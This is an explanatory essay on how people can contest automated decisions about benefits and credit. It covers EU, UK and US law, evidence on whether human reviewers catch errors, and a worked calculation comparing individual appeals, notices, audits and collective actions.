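European data protection authorities have said that an organisation cannot avoid the ban on "solely" automated decisions by having someone click "approve" as a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The woman's caseworker had a single button and no time to open the file. She would have a good argument that his involvement was only a token gesture, but she would first have to find out what he could do on his screen.

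In its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023, the court dealt with another way of avoiding the rule. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, gave them a poor score. SCHUFA would not reveal how it had weighted the applicant's data, and argued that it had only produced a score and the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had no way to get an explanation, because the bank did not know how the score was calculated and SCHUFA would not have had to tell them. The same reasoning would help the woman if a separate company ran the matching and the agency nearly always followed its results.

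In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, the court explained what such a person can demand. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated check rated the customer a poor credit risk. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step would be enough, but an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result might be. A company that considers this information a trade secret must show it to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the customer may see.

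This kind of explanation would help the woman. If the agency told her that her payment would have continued without the earnings in her record, she would know which fact to disprove. It would be less useful to someone whose score depended on hundreds of small factors, because changing any one of them might not change the result.

Article 22 may soon change. The European Commission proposed rewriting it in November 2025, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal moves away from a ban with limited exceptions. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note on a compromise from April, keeps the ban but clarifies that, under the exception for contracts, a company could treat an automated decision as necessary even if a person could have made it. A person could make almost any decision about a loan, so a strict reading of "necessary"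 would leave lenders very little to automate. The member states agreed on their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations between the EU's institutions come next.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation, which covers decisions a person makes with a program's help as well as fully automated ones. Under *Article 86*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a "high-risk" AI system and the decision significantly affects someone in a way that they believe harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can require "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the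 decision. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, which include decisions about public benefits.

The right has applied since 2 August 2026, but it is unclear how much anyone can use it yet. In July the Council of the EU (2026) and the European Parliament amended the Act, postponing most of the rules on high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. The amendments postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, but not Article 86. The woman could argue that Annex III already lists benefits decisions. The agency could reply that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply, and the amendments do not settle the point.

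The Act does not apply to high-risk systems already in use when the postponed rules start unless their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An agency that bought its program this year might therefore owe no explanation under Article 86 until then. The duty to tell people that a high-risk system is being used on them is also postponed, so some people may have a right to an explanation without knowing that such a system was used.

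The vendor will be able to influence whether the Act treats its program as high-risk. Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, summarises the Commission's draft guidelines, under which having a human reviewer does not affect the classification. That improves on Article 22, because the agency could not avoid the duty by adding a button for a caseworker to click. But the vendor can decide for itself that its program is exempt because, for instance, it performs only a "narrow procedural task". It might well describe comparing two sets of records that way, though the exemption does not cover systems that profile people. The original matching program may also be too simple to count as AI under the Act, as it may be under California's AB 316.

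### Britain's change of direction

Britain inherited Article 22 and has replaced most of it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, an organisation can generally make significant decisions by automated means alone if it tells people about the decision and lets them respond to it, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information such as health data. Those limits would cover an automated decision about whether the woman is disabled, but probably not one based on an earnings match.

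The British safeguards resemble those that the GDPR attaches to contracts and consent. But under a ban, a regulator can stop an unlawful system before anyone complains. If automation is lawful as long as people can contest the results, protection depends much more on whether they do.

### Due process

The US Constitution forbids the government to take a person's property without due process of law, and property can include benefits the person is already entitled to. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), George Eldridge argued that officials should have given him a hearing before they stopped his disability payments. The Supreme Court weighed his interest in the money, the risk of error, how much a hearing would reduce that risk, and the cost to the government. It decided that a hearing after the payments stopped was enough, partly because he would receive the missed payments if he won.

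That would be little help to a woman who has to pay her rent in the meantime. An earlier ruling, *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), required a hearing before officials stopped welfare payments, because people who qualify for welfare have almost nothing else to live on. The court thought disability benefits were different because they did not depend on financial need. If the woman's benefit depended on need, she would have a much stronger claim to keep her 900 a month until her hearing.

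People can also use due process to challenge the program itself. Idaho used a formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities, and at first refused to disclose it, calling it a trade secret. When the American Civil Liberties Union sued, its lawyers discovered that the state had thrown out about two-thirds of its records before building the formula because so many contained errors. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal judge ruled that the formula produced arbitrary results and that the state had violated due process. The state had to improve the formula and test it regularly. This remedy was closer to Kuflik's periodic review than to the single-case override Eldridge sought.

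### California and Colorado

Due process binds only the government, so people who want to contest a decision by a lender or an employer need other laws. California's privacy regulator has issued rules for businesses that use automated technology to make significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment or health care without meaningful human involvement. From January 2027, these businesses must tell people before using the technology, explain on request how it reached its result, and generally let them opt out. A business can often replace the opt-out with an appeal to a person who has the authority to reverse the decision. The rules do not apply to public agencies, so they would not help the woman.

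Colorado's law covers public benefits as well. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) says that if a program materially influences a decision that goes against someone, the organisation must explain the program's role in plain language within 30 days. The person can ask to see and correct the data, and can request "meaningful human review". The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 if the attorney general finishes the necessary rules in time, according to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026). In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) noted that a legal challenge by Elon Musk's x.AI could also delay it.

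The law firm Lathrop GPM says a meaningful review requires a trained person who has the authority to change the decision, considers the relevant primary evidence, and knows enough about the program to understand its limitations and the main factors behind its output. The reviewer must also not "default to system output". The caseworker who clicked "approve" would fail almost all of these requirements. The woman could point to each failure, which makes this definition much more useful to her than a bare right to "human intervention".

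An organisation owes this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", as ZwillGen points out. A company that refuses thousands of people a day could argue that having someone read all their files would cost too much, even though the people it refuses are the ones who most need this. The law also creates no new right to sue. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 the attorney general must first give the organisation 60 days to correct any violation that can be corrected.

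The agency might even claim that the law does not apply to it. As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's bill *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026) covered organisations "doing business in Colorado" and excluded some fraud-prevention technology that other laws require. If the enacted law kept this wording, a state agency could argue that it does not do business, or that the earnings check is fraud prevention.

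### Do human reviewers correct the machine?

Most of these rights lead to a human reviewer. In 2022 Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee such systems. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the required oversight, and argued that the policies do harm because they make flawed systems seem safe and let agencies and vendors shift blame to front-line staff. In experiments by Green and Yiling Chen, people predicted the risk of releasing defendants before trial. They did worse than the algorithm even when they could see its predictions, and could not reliably judge its accuracy.

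Records of real reviews raise similar concerns. Poland used a program to sort unemployed people into categories that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the category but did so in only 0.58 percent of cases. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of more than 300,000 refusals that a program had prepared for them. Cigna disputed the account. The Polish clerks could in principle have made so few changes because the program was excellent, but 1.2 seconds is too little time for anyone to review a medical claim.

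The design of decision software may make the people who use it feel less responsible for the outcome. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* describes a "moral buffer", a psychological distance from one's own actions that can develop when people see an interface as a legitimate authority. A caseworker who feels that the program stopped a payment may not feel that he should have checked the decision.

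People sometimes catch a program's mistakes. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screened reports of child neglect saw a risk score for each family, and a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the program when its score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. The staff had spoken to the people making the reports and could look at the family's records, so they had their own evidence to compare with the score. Colorado therefore seems right to insist on primary evidence.

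Green would let an agency adopt an algorithm only after it had justified using one and produced evidence that its proposed oversight works. *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* argues that organisations should generally not use such tools for high-stakes decisions unless the tools are significantly better than people, because the people overseeing them are likely to become complacent. This rule would reduce errors, but it offers nothing to the people harmed by those that remain. Green's proposal does more for them, provided the agency has to test whether its reviewers can find mistakes, for example by planting some.

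Green's evidence is also mainly about people who watch a stream of outputs for mistakes nobody has pointed out. A reviewer who handles an appeal has a much easier task. If the woman sends a letter from her former employer, the reviewer knows which fact is in dispute and can compare the letter with the record.

Perhaps the reviewer need not be human. The computer scientist H. S. Thompson argued that computers should not judge people unless they could recognise a shared humanity with them, because otherwise they would lack compassion and could not take responsibility for their decisions. This is a reasonable objection to some automated appeals, but compassion does not help to establish whose earnings are in a file. Compassion would matter more if the woman had missed the appeal deadline because she was in hospital and somebody had to decide whether to excuse her. A program could handle the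 first question and pass the second to an official.

### Few people appeal, and many of them win

Some of the best data on appeals comes from American health insurance. KFF, a health policy research organisation, reported in January 2025 that insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, wholly or partly refused about 3.2 million requests for advance approval of treatment in 2023. Patients and doctors appealed against 11.7 percent of these refusals, and insurers reversed 81.7 percent of those appealed. On the insurance marketplaces created by the Affordable Care Act, people appealed against fewer than 1 percent of refused claims that year, and insurers reversed 44 percent of those appealed.

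The figures include decisions by people as well as by programs. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the figures do not show that four-fifths of all refusals were wrong. But some unchallenged refusals must also have been wrong. If one in ten of the 2.8 million unchallenged Medicare Advantage refusals was wrong, that would be about 280,000 errors, nearly as many as the 306,000 refusals that appeals reversed.

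The Supreme Court faced the same problem in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, where the parties' reversal rates for disability decisions ranged from 3.3 to 58.6 percent, depending on how they counted. The higher rate was for people who had pursued their cases to a late stage of appeal, while the lower rate was for a much larger group, most of whom had not. An agency that wants to seem accurate will quote the lower rate, even though that rate counts everyone who gave up as correctly refused.

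### Forty corrections for 5,000 errors

A simple calculation shows how little individual appeals can achieve when few people use them. Let *N* be the number of decisions, *e* the share that are wrong, *a* the share of wronged people who appeal, and *w* the share of those appeals that succeed. The number of errors corrected is

*N* × *e* × *a* × *w*.

Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions and gets 5 percent of them, or 5,000, wrong. If 1 percent of the people wronged appeal, and 80 percent of those 50 appeals succeed, the agency corrects 40 errors and the other 4,960 stand. Even a perfect tribunal would correct only 50, so better reviewers make very little difference until more people appeal.

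The table compares some alternatives, each on its own, under the assumption that 60 percent of the errors, or 3,000, come from one shared fault, such as matching people by name and date of birth alone.

| Method | Assumption | Errors corrected | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual appeals | 1 percent of wronged people appeal and 80 percent of them win | 40 | 4,960 |
| Appeals after a clear notice to everyone | 10 percent appeal and 80 percent of them win | 400 | 4,600 |
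| Audit of 1,000 random decisions | The agency corrects only the errors in the sample | 50 | 4,950 |
| The same audit, followed by a search for the shared fault | The agency also reopens every affected file | 3,020 | 1,980 |
| Collective action that people must join | 10 percent of those affected by the fault join, and they win | 300 | 4,700 |
| Collective action covering everyone affected | The court orders the agency to reopen every affected file | 3,000 | 2,000 |

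The figures are invented, but the ranking depends mostly on whether a method requires each wronged person to act. The methods that correct thousands of errors do not require this.

### Telling everyone

A notice helps people who do not know that a program was involved in a decision or that they can challenge it. The notice should state the fact the decision was based on, because "our records show earnings from this employer" is much easier to disprove than "your circumstances have changed".

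A notice will also prompt appeals from people whose cases were decided correctly. If 1 percent of the other 95,000 people appeal, the agency will hear 950 cases on top of the 500 from people it wronged. If all 950 fail, the reversal rate will be 28 percent, compared with 80 percent for the 50 appeals in the first row of the table. The rate would fall even though the agency corrected ten times as many errors, so the reversal rate is a poor measure of whether an appeal system works.

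Even after receiving a notice, people still have to contest the decision themselves, and they may be ill, busy or afraid of losing more. If an agency already knows a rule is faulty, it should reopen the files itself rather than invite people to apply.

### Looking for errors nobody reported

An audit of 1,000 random decisions would usually estimate the 5 percent error rate to within about 1.4 percentage points. Random sampling works less well when errors are rare. The benefits program wrongly stops 30 of the 40,000 payments it checks, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain fewer than one of these errors on average, and almost half of samples would contain none. The agency should instead sample from the 400 payments the program stopped. Checking 100 of those would turn up seven or eight of the 30 errors on average.

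A thorough review can uncover many wrong decisions, as one did in Michigan. From 2013 to 2015, the state used a program called MiDAS to accuse tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud, and demanded repayment with heavy penalties. After a federal lawsuit, the state's unemployment agency re-examined its fraud findings. It found that 85 percent of the 40,195 made by the program alone were wrong, as were 44 percent of the 22,589 in which staff had played some part. The two groups may have contained different sorts of cases, so the gap does not measure how much the staff helped. But an error rate of 44 percent is strong evidence that their involvement was not an adequate safeguard.

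Audits achieve little if organisations can decide whether they need them. Since 2023 New York City has required employers to commission a yearly bias audit of certain automated hiring tools and publish the results. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. Employers could lawfully publish nothing if they judged that their tools fell outside the law, and outsiders could not tell whether they were right. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city had checked 32 companies and found one possible violation, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 among the same companies.

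### Suing together

A collective action lets people share the cost of proving that a system is faulty, which few could afford alone. It can also force an agency to compensate people for errors that individuals would never have pursued. The victims of MiDAS sued as a group, and Michigan agreed to pay $20 million in 2022, seven years after the period of the false accusations. The collective action over Robodebt was also slow, and a person who has lost an income needs a faster remedy.

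The rules on who belongs to the group matter as much as the court's decision. In the table, an action that covers everyone affected corrects ten times as many errors as one that people must join. Agencies can also try to settle with the named claimants before a court rules on the system, as they sometimes settle individual appeals.

Individual appeals remain useful even when an agency audits its system, because they reveal faults that nobody thought to look for. In the example, about 24 of the 40 successful appeals would come from the shared fault. An official who read those cases together could find the fault without a lawsuit and then reopen every file it had affected. If different officials handle the cases, the agency may correct all 24 errors and never look for the other 2,976.
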